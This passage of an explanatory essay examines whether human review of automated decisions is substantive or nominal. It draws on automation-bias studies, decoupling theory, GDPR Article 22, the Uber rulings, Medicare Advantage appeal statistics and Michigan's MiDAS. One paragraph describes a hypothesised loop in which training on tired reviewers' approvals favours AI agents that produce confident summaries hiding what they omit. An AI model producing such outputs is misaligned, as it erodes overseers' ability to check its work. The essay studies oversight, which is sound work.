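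The conditions may also matter. In Poland, the doctors did the unassisted procedures while their centres were routinely using AI, and some may have come to expect its help. The doctors in Norway knew that AI was no longer available. Both groups differ from a caseworker who only approves recommendations, because doctors using AI still move the camera and search for themselves.

### Why a better tool can weaken checking

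A reviewer may put in less effort simply because the tool is good. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this without the bonuses or competing tasks that reduce care in the multitask model. In a simple version, the tool finds the best decision in a share E of cases and gives no answer in the rest. The reviewer can find the best decision with probability e, but the effort this takes lowers her utility by ½e². A good decision raises her utility by b.

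Her effort makes a difference only when the tool fails. She therefore chooses e to make (1 − E) × b × e, minus the cost, as large as possible, which gives

e = (1 − E) × b.

The reviewer tries less as the tool gets better. The chance that at least one of them finds the best decision is 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e). The table uses b = 0.8 and assumes that the reviewer wants the same outcome as the agency.

| Tool finds it | Caseworker finds it | At least one does |
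|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A mediocre tool makes the agency's decisions worse than having no tool, because it reduces the caseworker's effort by more than it contributes. In this example, the tool must succeed in 75 percent of cases for decisions to be as good as they were without it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. It may also give the person the final say to make her work harder. This helps if her interests differ somewhat from the organisation's, because she then has a reason to find the option she prefers before the tool's recommendation decides the outcome.

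Athey and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. An organisation should want the better tool if the tool's quality hardly affects people's effort, or if people's interests are far from the organisation's. A nearly perfect tool should make the decisions itself. Their model also assumes that the AI returns a blank when it has no answer, whereas many real tools fail less helpfully. The software that stopped Ruth's benefit gave a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a blank.

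### The recruiter experiment

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each had an hour to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. Dell’Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no tool or one that was nearly perfect, about 85 percent accurate, or about 75 percent accurate. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

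He reports that recruiters with the 85 percent tool were less accurate than those with the 75 percent tool. But in deciding whether to interview, recruiters were right about 74 percent of the time with the better tool, 75 percent with the weaker one and 72 percent with no tool. A difference between the two tools as large as that would arise by chance about half the time. The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was still at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

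The effect on time was much stronger. Recruiters with no tool and those with the better tool spent about 20 seconds on each application, while those with the weaker tool spent nine or ten seconds more. The weaker tool seems to have made people more careful than usual, while the better one left their effort roughly unchanged, so "falling asleep" isn't quite the right description. An organisation with more cases than its reviewers can handle could not easily give them that extra time per case.

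The economist Collins (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, which is that the 85 percent accurate tool would have done better alone. Recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time, so for every hundred candidates they must have replaced at least eleven correct recommendations with wrong decisions, the opposite of automation bias. Collins concludes that people should not make simple predictions of this kind. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, because the descriptions of the two tools were so similar ("very well" against "well", for example). He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

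His conclusion depends on the task. The recruiters couldn't phone anyone and had no information that the tool lacked. Given enough time, Ruth's caseworker can open the payslips, which the tool never reads, and correct errors that would remain however accurately the tool added up the month's wages.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than its user can read them. The user comes to approve work she used to do, so she gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting the rare action she ought to stop. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators' skills fade while the situations left for them to handle are the hardest.

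Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. It relies on other researchers' measurements, some more relevant to the claim than others. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were not overseeing anything. A more relevant study found that experienced developers supervising coding agents often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers took shortcuts, but it would take a study that followed the same people over time to show that supervising agents had made them less able to check the agents' work.

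Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may favour agents that produce them, and later users will find it even harder to notice what a summary leaves out. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the whole loop in a working system.

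They expect critics to reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it runs. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is stronger because it identifies a real difference in the task. The second is harder to assess, because the Norwegian doctors show that exposure to AI doesn't always erode a skill. However, those doctors each used the software for around a hundred procedures or more, while a caseworker with three minutes per case would approve that many recommendations in a day.

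## Following the review procedure without understanding the decision

When a caseworker approves 120 recommendations a day, her agency records 120 completed reviews, and it may keep doing so after she stops opening the payslips. An auditor can check that the reviews were recorded by counting signatures. To find out whether the caseworker could have explained a decision, argued against it and changed it, the auditor has to learn what she saw, what she knew and what her managers let her do.

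### A complete file

Suppose Ruth's file contains the tool's recommendation, the caseworker's name, the time the caseworker approved it and a tick beside "I have considered all the relevant evidence". A substantive review requires time, information, competence, authority and incentive, but the file would look the same if the caseworker lacked any of them.

A reviewer may approve a recommendation without having had time to understand it. The file shows when she approved it, but it may not show that she had opened the case only forty seconds earlier. The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the example of social media moderators, who often have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged.

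She may have had enough time but too little information. If her screen shows Ruth's total earnings for January without the dates of the two wages, she can only check the addition, which is correct. An explanation from the software doesn't necessarily help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. "Earnings exceed the limit" is this kind of explanation, and in Ruth's case it would make the mistake more convincing.

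A caseworker who can see both dates may still lack the competence to interpret them, and conclude that Ruth had a good January. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, these users reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's scores, and some followed the scores without questioning them.

A reviewer may fully understand an error but lack the authority to correct it. If Ruth's caseworker can only add a note about the two paydays to the file, and nobody reads it, the decision stands. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

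A reviewer may also have no incentive to disagree with the tool, for example because she has to meet a target for agreeing with it. The EDPS also reports on a study of hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from a biased one. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

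An agency that worries about its reviews may ask for more paperwork. A written reason in the caseworker's own words is better evidence of a review than a ticked box, but if writing it takes one of the three minutes she has for each case, she has only two left to look at the payslips. She can also paste the same sentence into every file.

### Why organisations keep the form

Managers who won't pay for a substantive review could save even more by having none. Sociologists have studied why organisations keep procedures that do little for their work. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the people they depend on consider them proper. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if few people ride them. Meeting such expectations brings legitimacy, and with it money and public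 support, even if it makes the work less efficient. When a procedure gets in the way, the organisation can keep it on paper, do the work differently and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap, a practice known as decoupling.

Ruth's agency has a similar reason to keep requiring its caseworkers' signatures. They let a minister tell parliament that a trained person approves every decision to stop a benefit. The signatures cost the agency very little, and few members of parliament will ask how long each approval took.

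Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how this works when the expectation comes from the law, by studying American employers' response to civil rights legislation. The law prohibited discrimination but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Many employers created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules, which showed that they were making an effort whether or not they changed whom they hired. Edelman and several colleagues later examined about a thousand federal court opinions in a 2011 analysis. They found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked, which meant that employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them.

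"Meaningful human involvement" is vague enough that an organization could comply with symbolic structures, such as nominal reviews. But Edelman didn't think that symbolic structures were always useless, because the people who staff them may take the job seriously. A caseworker who now does nominal reviews already has a post, a login and colleagues, so a union or a new manager could more easily turn her job into a real check than create one from nothing.

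Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, people don't follow the rule, as when Ruth's caseworker doesn't open the payslips even though the manual requires it. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, as when she opens every payslip and completes a nine-point checklist that doesn't cover the date of payment.

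An inspector who compares the caseworker's conduct with the manual will notice the missing payslip check but not that the checklist is useless. Stricter enforcement would help with the missing check, but with the useless checklist it would take up more staff time without protecting anyone. Bromley and Powell think that means-ends decoupling has become more common as outsiders demand more audits and reports. This is plausible for automated decisions, since it is much easier to verify that a reviewer completed nine steps than that those steps would have caught an error.

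### How the law can reward a signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but it generally has to provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene.

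Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so having a reviewer can help an organisation avoid the restriction even if she does nothing. In the earlier example, a twenty-minute review cost Ruth's agency £8 and a two-minute glance cost 80p. If both count as human involvement, the agency can avoid the restriction for a tenth of the price. European regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that, like the ICO's, requires more than a "token gesture". To apply that test, someone still has to find out what the reviewer did.

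Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its products' environmental benefits. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. They also point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a human without giving further details.

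The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often companies do this. It suggests checking what effect the human has on decisions, and treating the lack of any evident effect as a likely sign of humanwashing. That test seems too strict, because even a careful reviewer would rarely change an excellent tool's decisions.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

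With two reviewers and written instructions to look further, Uber's procedure was better on paper than what many organisations offer. The court nevertheless overturned the lower court's view, concluding that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister on the drivers' side). Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome or, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint, what qualifications they had. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the drivers before closing their accounts, and held that those three decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22.

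Uber had interviewed the fourth driver first, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview is a good sign because the driver can mention facts that the software doesn't have. It also gives the driver a chance to question the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that research on oversight tends to neglect whether the people affected can do this. But the interviewer may have no power to keep the account open.

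Because of the interview, the fourth driver also didn't get an explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. The Austrian regulator had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated. Where the right did apply, the Amsterdam court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. They couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold everything. This also mattered in the Ola case, where drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score".

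Under these rulings, someone who has received a nominal review has to show that it was symbolic to obtain an explanation, but without an explanation she may not know enough to show it. The court reduced this problem by expecting Uber to describe what its reviewers had done, and drawing its own conclusion when Uber didn't. Even a favourable ruling may not produce the information quickly. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total represents 146 days of delay.

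In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign the refusal. Dutch courts may also have to decide how the article applies to decisions that no person reviews. In a collective claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides automatically.

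### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they received. Advisers supervised the software and had formal authority to change its result.

Clerks rarely overrode the software's profiles. The usual figure for the override rate is 0.58 percent, or about one profile in 170. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the scheme with the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon, said that clerks had little time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed that the process was objective. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and that the software presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers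 discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

The advisers therefore had problems with all five conditions. They had formal authority, but it had little effect because their office manager had told them not to use it. Someone reading the official rules would not have seen these problems.

### What an override rate can show

The Polish figure of 0.58 percent suggests weak oversight, but it doesn't show how many errors the advisers missed. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers change 5 of those decisions. Even if every change is correct, the reviewers miss 45 errors. In general, the share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

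This is an upper limit. If three of the five changes correct an error and two replace a correct decision with a wrong one, the number of errors falls only from 50 to 49. If more of the changes are wrong than right, the number of errors rises.

The limit depends entirely on how often the tool errs. The table keeps the override rate at 0.5 percent.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Most that five changes can correct |
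|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 100% |
| 5% | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 2.5% |

In the first row, at least three of the reviewers' five changes are mistakes, so they are intervening too often. In the second, the reviewers could have made no mistakes. The same override rate can therefore mean that people check too little, the right amount or too much. A low rate doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, as a company might claim, or that nobody is checking, as a critic might.

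Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure means little without a count of how many recommendations were wrong.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that produce reviews in name only. The paper offers a framework and no new data, but it suggests useful measurements, including the average time per review and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect. Ruth's agency could insert 50 recommendations it knows are wrong, with a safeguard so that no claimant loses money. If caseworkers rejected only five, the agency would know that they catch about 10 percent of such errors. Airports already do something like this by inserting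 images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Policymakers often respond to doubts about a tool by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must have discretion to depart from the tool. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" but don't define the term precisely.

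Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid and don't cover the many controversial tools that only make recommendations. Discretion often doesn't help, because people are bad at recognising which recommendations are wrong. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations and training don't guarantee meaningful oversight, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

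Some of the guidance he surveyed also treats very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated. That could turn the override rate into a target. If the tool errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers meet a 5 percent target by changing 50 decisions at random, they will correct two or three errors and create 47 or 48 new ones. The total will rise from 50 to about 95, but the agency could still cite the override rate as evidence that its reviewers are independent.

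Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad tool. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use one that can't change any.

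He proposes to move from individual to institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Before the tool affects anyone, developers would test whether people can oversee it, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way. In Ruth's agency, a test could have included a few claimants whose payday had moved and shown that caseworkers didn't notice them.

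### How far the evidence goes

Much of Green's evidence comes from prediction tasks, such as judging whether a defendant will commit another crime. He argues that it is harder to evaluate a good algorithm's prediction than to make one yourself. That may be true of predicting crime, but Ruth's caseworker is checking a fact about the past. Green also mentions a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

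A review of more than a hundred studies, which Wilson and colleagues cite, supports this distinction. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, because a combination can beat people working alone and still fall short of the AI. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better still. As in the recruiter experiment, a reviewer's usefulness seems to depend on whether she can do something the tool can't.

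Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but calls how much it would help an open empirical question. One promising method is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. He also doesn't want agencies to simply remove their reviewers.

His own proposal could suffer from the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. An agency could hire a consultant to write the justification, hold a public meeting that few people attend and obtain approval from councillors who don't understand the tool. The employers Edelman studied likewise created equal opportunity offices largely to appear compliant. Even an honest approval process would only establish that a tool works well enough on average, so Ruth would still need someone who could look at her payslips.

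### The moral crumple zone

Green also warns that human oversight policies shift the blame to front-line staff. He draws on the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed it in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and its designers.

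One of Elish's main cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation that had left them unprepared and then returned control to them in an emergency.

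Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. His department had decided to use such a system, and no detective could have changed that decision.

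This gives an organisation another reason to keep a nominal reviewer. If a claimant complains, Ruth's agency can point out that a trained caseworker approved the decision. The caseworker may then find it safest to agree with the tool. If she rejects a correct recommendation, the mistake is hers alone, rather than one she shares with the software and her colleagues. The EDPS mentions this fear as a reason reviewers don't use their authority.

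Elish draws on a few well-known accidents, which can't show how often operators take the blame. The argument can also make it too easy to excuse them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised Uber for relying on a system that didn't ensure she paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, which fits Elish's account. But the driver had a clear duty to watch the road and could have put the phone away, and investigators can hold her responsible without excusing Uber.

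Automated decisions in offices don't always follow the pattern either. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission and the anti-corruption inquiry concentrated on ministers and senior officials rather than the staff who answered the phones. In Amsterdam, the court held Uber responsible, rather than the risk team in Kraków. In both countries, outsiders used legal powers to find out how the organisation had made its decisions. Most individual complaints don't lead to such an inquiry, and the agency may look no further than the caseworker who approved the decision.

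## Why errors do not come back to the organisation

A manager who has cut review too far can correct the mistake only if she learns about the errors it causes. Customers usually return a faulty kettle, but she hears about a wrongly stopped benefit only if the claimant challenges the decision and several people inside the agency pass the news on.

### From the claimant to the manager

The table covers 1,000 hypothetical people whose benefit Ruth's agency has wrongly stopped. It uses the earlier assumption that one in ten of them appeals, and the other numbers are also invented.

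| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| The agency wrongly stops the benefit | 1,000 |
| The claimant notices | 950 |
| She understands that the agency made a mistake | 400 |
| She appeals | 100 |
| She wins | 80 |
| The agency records an error by the tool | 20 |
| The cost reaches the budget of the manager who cut review | 0 |

Almost everyone notices when the rent money doesn't arrive, but a small underpayment is easy to miss. Some Robodebt letters went to addresses that people had left years before. Hardly anyone complains about an error in their own favour, so the agency also learns very little about its false negatives from appeals.

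A claimant who notices may still believe the agency is right. If Ruth's letter says only that her January earnings exceeded the limit, her bank statement will seem to confirm it, because it shows two wages. If she sees the mistake, she has to fill in the forms before the deadline, while short of money. The official who hears her appeal may look at the same screen as the caseworker and reach the same decision.

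Suppose Ruth wins her appeal by sending in her payslips. A clerk may file the case under "new evidence supplied", although the agency could have asked for the payslips in the first place. The £100 cost of her appeal comes out of the appeals unit's budget, while the manager who cut review works in another department, whose accounts show only the saving. If appeals double, the head of the appeals unit has to explain the overspend.

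### The Inspector General's figures

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published two reports on denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage. They cover requests for post-acute care that 19 insurers processed in June 2024. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026) says LeadingAge and other groups representing care providers had asked for the investigation. Those providers earn more when insurers approve more care, but the reports' data came from the insurers.

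HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two most expensive kinds of facility. The table uses the denial rates from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

| Insurer | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 66% | 71% |
| Humana | 54% | 72% |
| CVS | 51% | 80% |
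| The other 16 together | 41% | 42% |

Insurers denied far fewer requests for skilled nursing facilities. The overall denial rate was 12 percent, and individual insurers ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). UnitedHealth denied 12.9 percent, about the same as in 2022. Humana denied 13.5 percent, more than double its 2022 rate, as the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

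Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed only 18 percent of the skilled-nursing denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. UnitedHealth received 42 percent of these appeals and reversed its decision in 99.7 percent of them, Healthcare Dive reported. CVS's insurer Aetna reversed its decision in 98.2 percent of its appeals and Humana in 92.1 percent, according to *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter strongly critical of the industry.

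Patients who won their appeals still lost time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts the average delay at five to six days. Many patients spend that time in hospital, paying part of the cost of each day. KFF also puts the average price of a skilled-nursing stay in traditional Medicare at $16,000. At that price, an insurer that wrongly denied 100 stays and reversed 17 would avoid paying about $1.3 million for the other 83, though it would spend some of that on appeals and other care for the same patients.

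When an insurer hires a contractor to decide requests, one company may also issue the denial and another reverse it. Half of the skilled-nursing requests went to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for competing insurers. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when insurers made the decision and 9 percent at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. HHS OIG suggested that contractors and insurers may follow different procedures or read Medicare's coverage rules differently, according to TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*.

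Regulators can't easily see this pattern either, because insurers don't yet have to report denials and appeals by type of service. HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, collect data on each request and name the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It has started a pilot and expects to require more detailed data from 2027, but KFF thinks the results won't be usable for several years.

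In November 2026, UnitedHealth also published an audit of its own insurance business, which found minor problems in how the business writes the medical policies it uses to decide approvals and denials. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit didn't evaluate how staff apply those policies. An audit of this kind can't identify reviewers who misapply a well-written policy.

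### The insurers' explanations

UnitedHealth didn't comment when the reports came out, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026). CVS told Becker's that it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that many denials result from missing documents and other administrative problems. Reversing a denial for missing documents would mean only that the hospital had since sent them.

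Hospitals' poor paperwork must explain some of the denials reversed on appeal, but it doesn't easily account for how much reversal rates vary by insurer and type of facility. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rates ranged from 14 percent at Humana to 86 percent at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. CVS reversed more than 80 percent of its rehabilitation denials on appeal but only 10 percent of those for long-term care hospitals. For paperwork to explain these gaps, hospitals would have to be much worse at it for some insurers and facilities than for others. Some of these percentages may also be based on few appeals.

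AHIP also argued that post-acute care is known for waste. Snowbeck cites an earlier Inspector General's estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. Waste is a good reason to review requests, but it is a poor explanation for reversing 99.7 percent of appealed denials, since an insurer that had refused wasteful care would presumably defend more of its refusals. The Better Medicare Alliance, another industry group, objected that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped 6.5 million prior authorisations.

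KFF suggests an explanation the insurers didn't offer, which is that they may overturn their own denials to protect their star ratings, Medicare's public quality scores. If an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and the insurer's rating falls if the reviewer overturns the denial. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant them all. The rating is meant to penalise insurers for their errors, but an insurer can protect it by covering the patients who appeal, without changing how it treats anyone else.

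### What appeals can prove

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and every failed one confirms a correct denial. Then a × r of all denials were certainly wrong. Nobody has checked the remaining 1 − a, so they could all have been right or all wrong. The wrong share of all denials therefore lies between

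a × r and a × r + (1 − a).

Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that insurers denied about 13,500 requests for skilled nursing. Of the 2,445 denials that were appealed, the insurers reversed 2,313 and upheld 132, so between 17 and 99 percent of all the denials were wrong. The UnitedHealth row below uses the same article's estimates of about 5,350 denials and 1,030 appeals.

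| Denials | Appeal rate (a) | Reversal rate (r) | Wrong share, at least | Wrong share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, all 19 insurers | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Skilled nursing, UnitedHealth | 19% | 99.7% | 19% | 99.9% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, all | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, all | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The width of the range is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A reversal rate of 99.7 percent leaves UnitedHealth's error rate almost as uncertain as a reversal rate of 50 percent would. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true error rate below the reversal rate, but some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

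The assumption about appeals is also doubtful. A denial overturned on appeal may have been reasonable if the insurer gave in to protect its star rating or the hospital sent a missing document, and the lower limit would then fall. An upheld denial can also be wrong, as with the vitamin D test that Cigna at first refused to pay for. According to Healthcare Dive, the investigators said their data can't show which denials were inappropriate.

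HHS OIG (2022) had earlier used a better method, which didn't depend on who appealed. It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and had coding experts and physicians examine the files. It found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (Connole, 2026). That estimate covers all kinds of care and is several years older, so it can't show how many of the 2024 denials were wrong, but the Inspector General plans a similar review of case files for post-acute care.

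### The 90 percent claim

The 90 percent "error rate" in the Lokken complaint against UnitedHealth is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The families' lawyers also say that about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

With the complaint's two figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would never be appealed, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether the process is good or bad. The 0.2 percent appeal rate seems to come from research on a different kind of health insurance and is probably too low. If 18 percent appealed, as in the Inspector General's data, the range would still be 16 to 98 percent.

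A reversal also applies to the insurer's decision, not the tool's forecast. nH Predict might correctly estimate that patients like Gene Lokken usually leave after 19 days, but the insurer would still be wrong to stop paying on day 19 if he couldn't yet walk. The 97 percent reversal rate for naviHealth's denials doesn't confirm the lawsuit's claim, because those denials kept patients out of a facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about when payment stops after admission.

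In July 2026 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for figures on that second kind of decision. In a letter published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), they requested the number of notices ending coverage, the number of appeals and the share that succeeded. They also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage, and how soon the new notice came. These patients have to start a new appeal, however strong their first one was.

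### Michigan's fraud software

An organisation can also count its errors as achievements. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost about $47 million. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' wage records. Employers reported wages quarterly, and MiDAS sometimes spread them evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual earnings.

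When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. It recorded fraud if she chose certain answers or didn't reply within ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefit with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first heard of the accusation when their refund didn't arrive, long after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

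Around the time of the launch, the agency shed about 400 workers, roughly a third of its staff. Michigan newspapers reported that the agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that state lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

Suppose an agency makes 100 fraud findings of $1,000 each. With the full penalty, it demands $5,000 for each finding, or $500,000 in total. If 85 of the findings are wrong, $425,000 of that has no basis. Removing every error would cut the total to $75,000, and an official who judged the fraud unit by the money it claimed would think its performance had collapsed.

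Lawyers, journalists and a member of Congress pressed the state to re-examine its fraud findings. In 2015 the agency stopped relying on the software alone to determine fraud, and by August 2017 it had reviewed about 62,800 findings.

| How the agency made the finding | Number | Share it later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

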